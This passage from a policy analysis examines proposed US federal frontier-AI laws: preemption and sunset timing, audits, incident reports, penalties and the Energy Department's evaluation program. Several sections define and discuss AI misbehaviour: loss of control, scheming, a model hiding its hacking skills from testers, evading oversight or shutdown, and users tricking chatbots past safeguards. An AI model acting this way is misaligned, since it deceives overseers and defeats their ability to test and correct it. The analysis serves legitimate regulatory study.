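Section 121 has no delayed start, so California would have to stop enforcing most of SB 53's framework duty immediately, a year before the federal duty began. In 2027 a large developer could abandon the safety plan it had published under California law, probably without a state or federal penalty. The federal release reports would not replace that plan, because they must describe risk assessments made under a developer's framework, which developers would not yet be required to have.

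New York and Illinois would lose the core of their frontier laws on the day those laws took effect. The federal delay matters less for audits, because Illinois does not require them until 2028 either.

Incident reporting might start late because the Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI and three more months to appoint its director. If it used all that time, the director would take office on 2 June 2027, four weeks before the reporting channel was due. From the first day, whether or not the channel was ready, developers would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

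State attorneys general might also have to wait to sue over the federal duties. They would first have to opt in under federal regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for those regulations.

A large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and "semi-annually thereafter". Four of these engagements would fall due before the duty expires, and a fifth on the day it expires. Another subsection lets the director order audits "more frequently than once every 12 months", which would make more sense if audits were normally yearly, and then only two would fall due before the duty expires. But four is the better count, because the main duty and the rules on supplementary reports both use the half-yearly wording.

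Even four audits would require licensed auditors by January 2028, and the draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules. A director who started in June 2027 would have seven months to propose rules, take public comments, issue the final version and review applications. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would make this work a top priority, since Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. If no auditor had a license until spring 2028, developers could not meet the first deadline, and the number of audits would probably fall to three. Section 121 would block the state laws in the meantime.

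The developer might also not report on the last audit. A developer has 30 days after an audit to report to CAISI, so if the last audit finished after 1 December 2029, the duty would lapse before the report was due.

Most of these dates would move if Congress acted later, but the funding dates are fixed. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, which ends on 30 September 2029. If the draft became law in January 2028, that authorization would run out fifteen months before the program ended. CAISI could still spend any money left over and collect fees from auditors and large developers.

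### Start dates and permanent clauses in the Blackburn draft

The Blackburn draft takes effect 180 days after enactment, except for several provisions with their own effective dates. The next table assumes the same enactment date.

| Provision of the Blackburn draft | Start |
| --- | --- |
| Subpoenas that let copyright owners find out whether a developer trained on their work | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbot rules, product liability and developers' duty to join the Department of Energy's evaluation program | 30 June 2027 |
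| Option for users to switch off feeds based on their personal data | 1 January 2028 |
| Platforms' main duties on children's online safety | 1 July 2028 |
| Tools for marking the origin of digital content; repeal of Section 230 | 1 January 2029 |

The Secretary of Energy must establish the evaluation program within 90 days of enactment, but the title of the bill that creates it has no start date of its own, so the 180-day default seems to apply. A court would probably treat the 90-day deadline as an exception for the Secretary and let developers wait the full 180 days. The program ends after seven years, on 1 January 2034 in this example, unless Congress renews it.

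The draft's clauses on state law have no end date. This matters mainly for digital replicas, because the draft preserves only state claims that existed before it was enacted. If a state created a right in March 2027 to sue over AI copies of singers' voices, people could use it until the federal clause took effect on 30 June. They would then lose it for songs and films until Congress changed the law.

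### How state laws would return

Section 121 would stop states from enforcing their laws on model development but would not repeal them. From 1 January 2030, California could enforce all of SB 53 again without passing a new law. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that state insolvency laws suspended by a federal bankruptcy act operated again after Congress repealed the act.

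Companies would have no time to adjust unless a state gave them a grace period. SB 53's start date would be four years in the past, so large developers would immediately need a framework that complies with California law. Most could probably adapt their federal framework because, as Bullock notes, the draft copies some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

**Conduct during the gap.** It is less clear whether a state could penalize a company in 2030 for something it did in 2028. In California, SB 53's exception for preempted duties probably rules this out, because a company that skipped a safety test in 2028 would have broken no state duty.

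California's AB 2013, which requires a summary of a chatbot's training data, is a harder case. If a company released a chatbot without the summary in 2028, it could argue that its only duty arose at release, when federal law blocked the requirement. California could reply that the company was still offering the chatbot without a summary in 2030. The company has the better argument against penalties for 2028 and 2029, since section 121 would bar states from continuing such a law "in effect" as well as from enforcing it. California would have a better chance of requiring the summary from 2030 on.

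Section 121 also says that no state may "establish" a law on model development. Suppose Texas passed one in 2029, to take effect when section 121 lapsed. A company could argue that the law was void because Texas had no power to establish it in 2029. Texas could answer that a law is not established until it binds someone. If a court held the law void, Texas might have to wait until 2031 to pass it again, because its legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

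A general federal statute preserves penalties after a temporary law expires, so the Attorney General could still sue in 2030 over a violation in 2029. But the evidence might be gone by then, because Section 112's requirement that developers and auditors keep audit records for at least five years expires with the section after three.

The same section exempts audit reports from freedom-of-information requests and protects auditors from most lawsuits. Once the section lapses, a newspaper could request reports that companies had submitted in confidence, although the general exemption for trade secrets would still cover parts of them. Someone harmed by an AI model in 2031 might try to sue the firm that audited it in 2029. Congress could avoid these problems by keeping the clauses on records, confidentiality and immunity in force after the audits end.

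### Is three years the right length?

Three years is much shorter than the ten-year moratorium the House passed in 2025, and a short limit reduces the harm if the federal program fails. Bullock says the draft's value depends on CAISI and the Commerce Department doing "a decent job" of carrying it out. If they did not, states would regain their powers after three years without a vote in Congress.

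The sunset would also give Congress a reason to return to the subject. From 1 January 2028, CAISI's director would have to send Congress a yearly report with recommendations, including on gaps in the center's legal powers. On the assumed timeline, the first report would be due on the same day as the frameworks, and the third on the day everything lapsed. Only the second, due in January 2029, could use audit results and reach Congress before the lapse, and at most two rounds of audits would be available by then.

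Bullock objects that even three years of preemption would do harm. He worries less about losing existing laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its risks harder to deny. Recent history supports his concern, since states enacted all three of their frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described state lawmakers as "on edge" about losing their power to regulate.

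Bullock also warns that the draft might lock in an inadequate 2026 framework "indefinitely", because federal laws are much harder to pass than state ones. This seems to overlook the sunset, but Congress often renews temporary laws. In a close precedent, it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, extended the ban several times, and made it permanent in 2016.

The separate sunset clauses also create a risk that Congress could renew section 121 alone and let the federal duties lapse. That would leave a moratorium on state laws about model development and revive the constitutional doubt about barring state laws without regulating companies federally. A single sunset clause for all four provisions would make this harder, although a later Congress could still separate them. The default offers some protection, because if Congress did nothing, developers would face the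 state laws again and supporters of federal oversight would lose the audits.

A short sunset also makes planning difficult for companies. In mid-2029, a developer planning a 2030 release could not know whether federal or state rules would apply to the model's development. An audit firm would have to hire specialists and get a license for work that the draft guarantees for only two years. Yet the sponsors wrote, in an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper, that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

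The sunset also weakens one of Bullock's main reasons for wanting a federal program. He argues that the government needs to start building technical expertise now because it can't do so in days or months. He adds that even a program that began badly would give later officials legal powers to use once they took the risks seriously, but under the draft those powers might have expired by then.

Congress could instead make the federal duties permanent and let only preemption expire. The audits would then continue after 2030, and states could again add their own rules. Developers would like this less, since they would have to follow both federal and state rules.

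## What would the Great American AI Act require of frontier developers?

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require companies that train the largest AI models to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The biggest of these companies would also have to hire licensed auditors. No company would need approval before releasing a model, and a company might not have to fix problems its auditor found. While in effect, these duties would replace the state safety rules that section 121 would block.

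### Who would have duties

The U.S. House of Representatives print of the draft defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each running nonstop at a quadrillion operations per second, would need nearly four months to reach that total. The count includes later fine-tuning by the same developer, so a company could not stay under the limit by splitting training into stages.

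The draft defines a *frontier developer* as a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A *large frontier developer* is one with more than $500 million. The draft names no companies, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits.

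| Duty | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed auditor | No | Yes |
| Not retaliate against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The definition of "affiliate" covers companies only if one controls the other, or the same owner controls both, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A large technology company could then escape all the duties based on revenue by moving its AI work into such a subsidiary with no sales of its own. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the purpose of counting affiliates, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

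The Act also leaves unclear whether a company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier model that someone else trained. Section 121 treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version, but only for preemption. The general definitions in section 101 don't address the question.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The published plans and the audits concern only *catastrophic risk*. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property damage above $1 billion. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

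- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that isn't publicly available.
- The model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model, again with no meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Risks from the federal government's own lawful activities don't count.

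The condition on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. Suppose a criminal asks a model to find a flaw in hospital software, then uses the flaw to shut down a hundred hospitals. The risk would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how many patients died, because a person directed the attack. The gap is odd because, according to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

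### How much risk is acceptable?

Auditors would have to judge whether a company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions pass this test if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The draft gives no formula, but the natural method is to multiply the harm from each possible catastrophe by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the expected benefits.

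For example, a model with expected benefits of $2 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to cause a $500 billion pandemic would pass, because the expected loss is $500 million. Suppose a $1 million filter would halve the chance of the pandemic, saving $250 million in expected losses. The test would not require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. But in a negligence case, a jury could ask why the company had left out such a cheap precaution. Since the draft preserves negligence cases, ordinary injury law could require more of a developer than the federal audit does.

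The test also allows a more useful model to pose more risk. That is reasonable, but the best-informed forecasts of a model's benefits will usually come from the company that wants to sell it. The draft doesn't specify how to compare deaths with financial gains, or whether the company's profits count as benefits.

Section 112 would also require auditors to apply the test "for each category" of catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore compare all of a model's benefits with the expected loss from each category separately. The model with $2 billion in benefits could then pass with an expected loss of $1.5 billion from biological weapons and another $1.5 billion from cyberattacks, although the combined loss exceeds the benefits. CAISI, the Commerce Department center that would run the program, would have to settle these questions in its rules for auditors.

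### Safety plans and release reports

Section 111 would require each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. The developer would have to explain how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, how it checks whether a model has crossed them, and how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use. It would also have to explain how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. It would have to review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

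The company chooses its own thresholds, but it must then "comply with" its framework, so breaking a promise in it violates federal law. This could encourage companies to promise little. Bullock mentions that xAI's framework under California's SB 53 describes its practices in cursory, general terms and still satisfies the state law. The draft partly addresses this problem, because the Commerce Department could set the "minimum quality" of the documents companies publish. Bullock considers this rulemaking power one of the draft's main advantages over the state laws.

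Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It also describes each risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework, with the results. Developers below the $500 million threshold don't need a framework, so their reports could omit the risk assessments.

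Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for five years. Developers may not knowingly give a false impression of their risks or precautions, but this ban applies only to release reports. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk has no such limit.

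### Incident reports

The Act would require frontier developers to report a *critical safety incident* to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. A critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures or a loss of control of the model. Members of the public could also send CAISI confidential reports.

The category for failed risk-mitigation measures could be very broad, because it requires no harm and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Users often trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards. If each of these failures counted as an incident, CAISI could receive thousands of trivial reports and have trouble finding the serious ones.

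If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. According to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this report goes to CAISI, but the bill's text requires a report to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", which could be the FBI or a local police department. If thieves were using a stolen model to plan a poisoning, the police might hear about it on the first day and CAISI, which would have the AI experts, two weeks later.

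CAISI might never receive a report of an incident that poses an imminent risk. The 15-day duty applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent risk, so a developer could argue that the report to the police replaces the one to CAISI. Reading the bill to require both reports makes more sense, and a court would probably read it that way. The sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring developers to send the 24-hour report to CAISI as well, and their summary is already written as if the bill did this.

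The draft is weaker than California's SB 53, which requires regular reports on the risks of models that a company uses internally. CAISI would have to open a channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, but section 111 does not require them to send reports.

### One audit from start to finish

Section 112 would create a new kind of auditing firm, the independent verification organization (IVO). A firm that wants to become one must send CAISI a plan describing its tests, its methods for checking compliance and its procedure for getting companies to correct problems. CAISI must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the firm audits reach acceptable levels of mitigation. This is a demanding standard because the methods are so new.

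A large developer then hires the firm and gives it timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer may impose reasonable security rules to protect its trade secrets. If these rules or other limits materially restrict the audit, the auditor must describe them in its report.

Suppose the auditor finishes on 1 March and finds that the company tests only in English whether its model helps with biological weapons. In its report to CAISI, the auditor assesses whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough, and recommends tests in other languages. The auditor's lead partner signs the report and certifies that it is accurate and that the auditor has no conflicts of interest.

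The company has 30 days, until 31 March, to send CAISI its own report. The report must summarize the findings and recommendations, list anything the company has done or intends to do in response, and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within another 14 days, the company must describe to the auditor "the actions that it has taken, if any". The words "if any" suggest that the drafters expected some companies to take no action.

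The auditor continues to monitor the company between its half-yearly audits. Suppose that on 10 June the auditor learns of a new ability in the model and concludes that its earlier finding of acceptable mitigation no longer holds. The auditor must alert CAISI within seven days. If it does so on 17 June, the company must respond to CAISI by 24 June, again with the auditor's opinion, and tell the auditor by 8 July what it has done.

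The auditor may refer any violation of section 112 to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have joined the program. It must do so within seven days if the violation poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Seven days is a long time to wait when a catastrophe is imminent, and developers have only 24 hours to report an incident that threatens a single life. The referral is also mandatory only if the developer has broken the audit rules, however serious the danger. The company in the example could refuse to test in other languages without breaking those rules, so the auditor would not have to refer it.

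The public would see little of this process. The draft exempts audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of its findings across all companies, so a reader could learn that some developers had serious weaknesses but not which ones.

### Penalties and lawsuits

A developer that violates section 111 would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so publishing a framework 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to Zweifel-Keegan. A violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, which would ruin a company just above the $500 million threshold, though the largest companies could bear it.

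Section 112 sets the same maximum penalty, but only for some of its duties. A company could face penalties for failing to hire an auditor, give it access, send the 30-day report or keep records, and for misrepresentations in that report. The penalties don't cover the duty to respond to an alert between audits or the duty to obtain an extra audit when CAISI orders one. A court could still order the company to comply with those duties, because injunctions are available for the whole section.

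State attorneys general who join the program could seek the same penalties and injunctions as the US Attorney General. In the FAQ, Trahan's office says this is a safeguard "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The safeguard is limited, because if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, any state lawsuit would have to stop while the federal case continued. The state lawsuit could resume only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end the state's case too.

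The bill's text gives state attorneys general incident reports, auditors' reports and referrals, but not the companies' 30-day reports or the redacted parts of their frameworks. The FAQ, however, claims that they could receive "all non-public information" from the program.

The draft gives injured people no right to sue a developer for violating these sections, so they would have to rely on existing law. It also makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited, unless its willful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. Someone who lost only property could therefore recover nothing from the auditor. Other victims would have to prove the misconduct and the harm it caused by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that had followed CAISI's rules would be immune even if they did.

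Without the immunity there might be no auditors, because a small firm could hardly buy insurance against a disaster that by definition might cost more than $1 billion. But the immunity also removes one incentive for auditors to be careful.

### Whistleblowers

Section 113 would bar employers from punishing workers, including contractors and former employees, for reporting an "AI violation" to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a superior. A worker who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who wins would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that cover legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to take these rights away or force disputes into arbitration.

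The main criticism is that the Act defines an AI violation as only a violation of federal law. Bullock calls this a serious defect because legal work on frontier models could create grave risks. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety.

Section 113 may protect more disclosures than Bullock's account suggests. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 113 is mostly about private employers, so the reference would do very little unless it extended the same protection to their workers. An AI company could still argue that those paragraphs protect only civil servants. No worker should have to rely on winning that argument, and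 the sponsors could easily write the protection out in full.

### CAISI's budget and the confidentiality rule

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current funding is $15 million, according to Trahan's office. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary.

The center would have funding but little authority over developers. It could evaluate AI systems, but section 102 does not authorize it to require developers to provide a model for testing. Its guidelines for industry would be voluntary.

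Section 102 also contains a confidentiality rule that could interfere with enforcement (page 24 of the print). The rule covers information that a private organization provides to CAISI "pursuant to subsection (c)", which lists CAISI's duties. No federal, state or local government may use this information "to regulate an activity of such entity with respect to which such information relates". CAISI's duties include reviewing audit results and referring matters to the Attorney General for enforcement. A developer facing a penalty could therefore argue that the government was breaking the rule by using the developer's own reports against it.

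This argument would probably fail. Developers send incident and audit reports because sections 111 and 112 require them to, not "pursuant to" the list of CAISI's duties. The auditor's report comes from the auditor, so the rule would at most protect the auditor's activities. The developer's reading would also make licensing impossible, because CAISI couldn't refuse a license over something in the applicant's own plan, and courts avoid readings that make one part of a section defeat another.

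The rule would matter more when a developer shares information voluntarily. Suppose a company lent CAISI an unreleased model and CAISI discovered that it could help someone make a nerve agent. The government could not use that information to restrict the model, though it might act on evidence from another source. One argument for the rule is that companies share more when they don't fear punishment. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which section 301 of the draft would extend, similarly protects companies that share information on hacking threats. However, it protects only "lawful activities", a limit that section 102 lacks.

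The sponsors could avoid litigation by stating that the rule doesn't apply to information that sections 111 and 112 require. Without such an exception, a developer could use the argument to delay a case, even one it eventually lost.

### Could anything stop a release?

Under the draft, only a court could stop a model's release. The bill relies on public disclosure instead of government approval, as American Action Forum points out. CAISI could not order a company to hold back a model, and an auditor's finding that its precautions were inadequate would have no automatic effect.

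A court could block a model's release if it broke the company's own framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model that had crossed a certain threshold, releasing one anyway would violate section 111, and a federal or state attorney general could seek an injunction. But the company could change the framework first. It would have 30 days after the change to publish the new version with its reasons, so it could loosen a threshold and release the model the next day, weeks before publishing either.

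Timing would be a problem even if the company did not change its framework. The draft lets the company publish its release report on the day of release and requires no earlier notice to the government. Unless the auditor or an employee warned them, officials would usually learn of the release when the public did. A court could then order the company to withdraw a chatbot, but it could not recall model weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

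The Commerce Department might be able to do more through regulation. Section 111 lets it set "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk. It could try to require every framework to forbid releasing models above a certain danger level, and the duty to comply with the framework would then work as a safety standard. Developers would object that section 111 only requires them to disclose the thresholds they use. They might well win, since courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

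The government would keep its existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Bullock thinks that episode shows why Congress should create a proper legal process for dangerous models. The June draft would not create one, so an administration worried about a model would still have to improvise.

### Criticism of the audits and thresholds

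Bullock calls the draft's safety program the best publicly proposed at the federal level, but he has the same worry about audits. CAISI could have a company punished for refusing to hire an auditor or open its records, but a company that did both might be free to ignore every recommendation. He thinks CAISI might fill this gap by regulation, but he would prefer that the statute grant the power explicitly, because courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. A safety group quoted by Roll Call said the draft as a whole did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

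Another concern is that developers choose and pay their auditors. Bullock fears that auditors will compete to give their customers the least trouble under Illinois's law, which has the same arrangement. He thinks federal licensing could in theory prevent this, because CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke weak auditors' licenses, but only if the government ran the program competently. Trahan's office adds that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Both replies depend on CAISI, because the draft leaves it to write the conflict rules and the auditors' immunity removes most of the pressure that lawsuits would otherwise provide.

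The rules on revoking licenses could punish honest auditors. CAISI must revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor has "verified" fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, but the draft doesn't define "verified." If the word covers every model the firm has audited, an auditor that reported a dangerous model could lose its license because of that report.

The computing threshold is simple to apply because a company knows roughly how much computing it has used. But developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less, so a fixed limit could miss dangerous models in future. Under the Act, the Commerce Department could clarify what counts as a substantial change to a model, but CAISI's director could only recommend that Congress change the thresholds for models and developers. This is narrower than the description from Trahan's office, which claims that the department could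 make rules "updating key statutory definitions".

The sponsors answered several of these criticisms in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The table compares the June draft with the new bill's text, as posted on Trahan's website.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks that people direct | Probably outside "catastrophic risk" | Covered if the model helps with a cyber weapon |
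| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Channel for reports, but no duty to send them | Summary normally due every three months |
| Licensed IVO required for | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Audit reports | Confidential | Published with redactions |
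| Changing the thresholds | Only Congress | Commerce Department may raise them but not lower them |
| Stopping a model | Only a court | Commerce Department, by emergency order |
| Whistleblowers | Section 113 | No section |

Developers below the new IVO threshold would still need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks if they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Obernolte said the new bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The higher IVO threshold fits that aim, but fewer companies would have an auditor judging whether their precautions are good enough. The computing limit could also be raised but never lowered, so adjusting it could not bring in dangerous models that need less computing.

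The largest addition is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the company could challenge it in federal court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent the government from repeating the June export controls if it cited such a risk as its reason.

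AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but praised the new bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement also carried by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge also supports the new bill, and its call for binding rules on frontier models during development, before release and afterwards is quoted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

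Before the FRONTIER Act appeared, Bullock wrote that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix both the audit and the whistleblower provisions. The bill only partly fixes the audit provisions. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but a company could still reject advice about less urgent dangers. The bill drops the whistleblower section, so workers would have to rely on existing federal and state law.

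## What would the Blackburn draft require of AI developers?

The Blackburn draft would let the Energy Department examine the largest AI systems, and it would make every AI developer easier to sue. Unlike the Obernolte–Trahan draft, it would not require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Its other requirements mostly concern chatbots, children and political bias.

### The Energy Department's evaluation program

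Title VI applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Obernolte–Trahan draft uses the same threshold, but Title VI has no revenue test. The text from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Someone who has only taken steps to start a training run also counts. Title VI would therefore cover a well-funded startup with no sales. It might also cover the hospital from the earlier example if the freely available model the hospital fine-tuned had crossed the threshold, because Title VI doesn't define substantial modification.

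These developers must take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. They must also give the Secretary of Energy, on request, any materials "necessary to carry out the program". The Secretary may ask for a system's code, training data and weights, and details of how the company trained it. Section 602 bars anyone who hasn't met these duties from deploying such a system, whether by selling access or by posting its weights online for free.

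The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. It also applies to a refusal to take part, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping the system for its own staff. The Obernolte–Trahan draft caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million a day.

A developer would have to take part in the program, but its system wouldn't have to pass a test. If a company handed over a new model's weights and the department's testers found that the model hid its hacking skills from them, the department would have to send the company a formal report identifying the risk. The company could still release the model the next day. If it had refused to hand over the weights, releasing the model would have been illegal, even if the model was safe.

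In practice the condition could be stricter, because Title VI doesn't define "participate". The Secretary could argue that a company hasn't participated until the department finishes its tests, and the draft sets no deadline for finishing them. Repeated requests for more material could also delay a release. A company could reply that the program need only "offer" testing, and that Congress would have written a waiting period if it had wanted one. The company's reading is better, but few companies would want to test it in court when the fines are at least $1 million a day.

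In its tests, the department would have to attack each system's safeguards with methods at least as good as those it expects from real attackers. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. The department is well suited to this work because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and already has secure facilities. But the draft doesn't require it to publish any results, so the public would learn less about frontier models than under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, even though the government would learn more.

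### Loss of control and scheming

The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of control, scheming, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which seems hard to measure in a laboratory.

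Under Title VI, an AI system is out of control if it does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

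Only the last item requires any harm. Read literally, the first item would cover a chatbot that answers in Spanish after its operator has told it to use English. If testers counted every such lapse, a finding that a model had lost control 10,000 times would mean very little. The broad definition causes few problems in Title VI, because developers do not have to report these incidents and face no penalty for them. It would cause more if Congress later used it to decide which models a company may release.

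*Scheming* is behavior by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators". The draft gives the examples of a system hiding its true capabilities and objectives, and trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. This definition is narrower because it requires deception, which is hard to prove. For example, if a model does badly on a hacking test, the testers need to work out whether it lacks the skills or is hiding them.

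### Plans for superintelligence

The program would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach *artificial superintelligence*. The term usually means AI far more capable than the best human experts, but Title VI's definition is less demanding. It covers any system that can work independently for long periods toward broad goals, match human performance on most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. It also covers any system that someone could easily modify to do all this.

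If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the program must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This requires only proposals and gives nobody the power to take over a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, so nationalizing an AI company would almost certainly require another law.

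The Secretary's plan for permanent federal oversight is due 360 days after enactment and must be updated every year. It must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. If participation became compulsory for developers 180 days after enactment, the first plan could draw on only about six months of it.

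The plan could matter more to developers than the program, because it could lead to the pass-or-fail test that Title VI lacks. The plan could also propose a new agency, although the White House has asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI.

### The objection to handing over code and weights

Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Duball that the requirement to hand over materials was "an extraordinary federal 'ask'". She said no US regulator, even in pharmaceuticals or defense, had ever made companies surrender all their intellectual property on demand as a condition of operating. She thinks the requirement raises serious constitutional questions, including whether the government would be taking private property.

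The Secretary could request only what the program needs, so "all" is a slight exaggeration, but the draft's examples cover most of what makes an AI company valuable. The Supreme Court considered a similar demand in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker had given regulators its trade secrets. The Court treated the secrets as property, but held that a company had no claim if it submitted them knowing how the government could use them, because it received permission to sell its pesticide in return.

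In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to growers who had to give the government part of their raisin crop. It pointed out that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not hazardous. The government could reasonably argue that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon is more like a pesticide.

Leong's concern about what the government might do with the material is harder to answer. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model. Title VI contains no rules on storing the weights securely, limiting their use or returning them. Existing federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but that may not reassure a company whose weights are on a government server. Title IX of the draft would limit access to confidential material that companies voluntarily give CAISI, and Blackburn could add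 a similar limit to Title VI.

### The duty of care for chatbots

Title I would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating their products, and to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to users. The duty would apply to developers of any size, but it would not cover chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as an airline's assistant that can discuss only bookings.

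The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules on minimum safeguards and enforce the duty. It could, for example, require chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. The draft sets no deadline for these rules.

Title I protects only a chatbot's users. If a chatbot encouraged a man to attack his neighbor, the neighbor would have to rely on other law. Individuals could not sue under Title I, though state attorneys general could seek compensation on their behalf.

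A drafting mistake makes even the states' power to sue uncertain. The draft lets a state sue when a "covered platform" violates Title I, but that title regulates chatbot developers and never defines "covered platform." The term appears to come from the children's safety bill in Title IV. A court would probably let states sue anyway, since the clause would otherwise have almost no effect.

### Who could sue, and for what

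Title VII, which comes from a bill by Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would give individuals the right to sue. According to Roll Call, it would classify AI systems as products, which would defeat, at least in federal claims, the chatbot companies' argument that they provide services. Title VII has no size threshold, so it would cover a small company selling a homework app as well as a frontier developer.

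A person suing a developer could rely on any of four grounds:

| Ground | What the person must prove |
| --- | --- |
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system |
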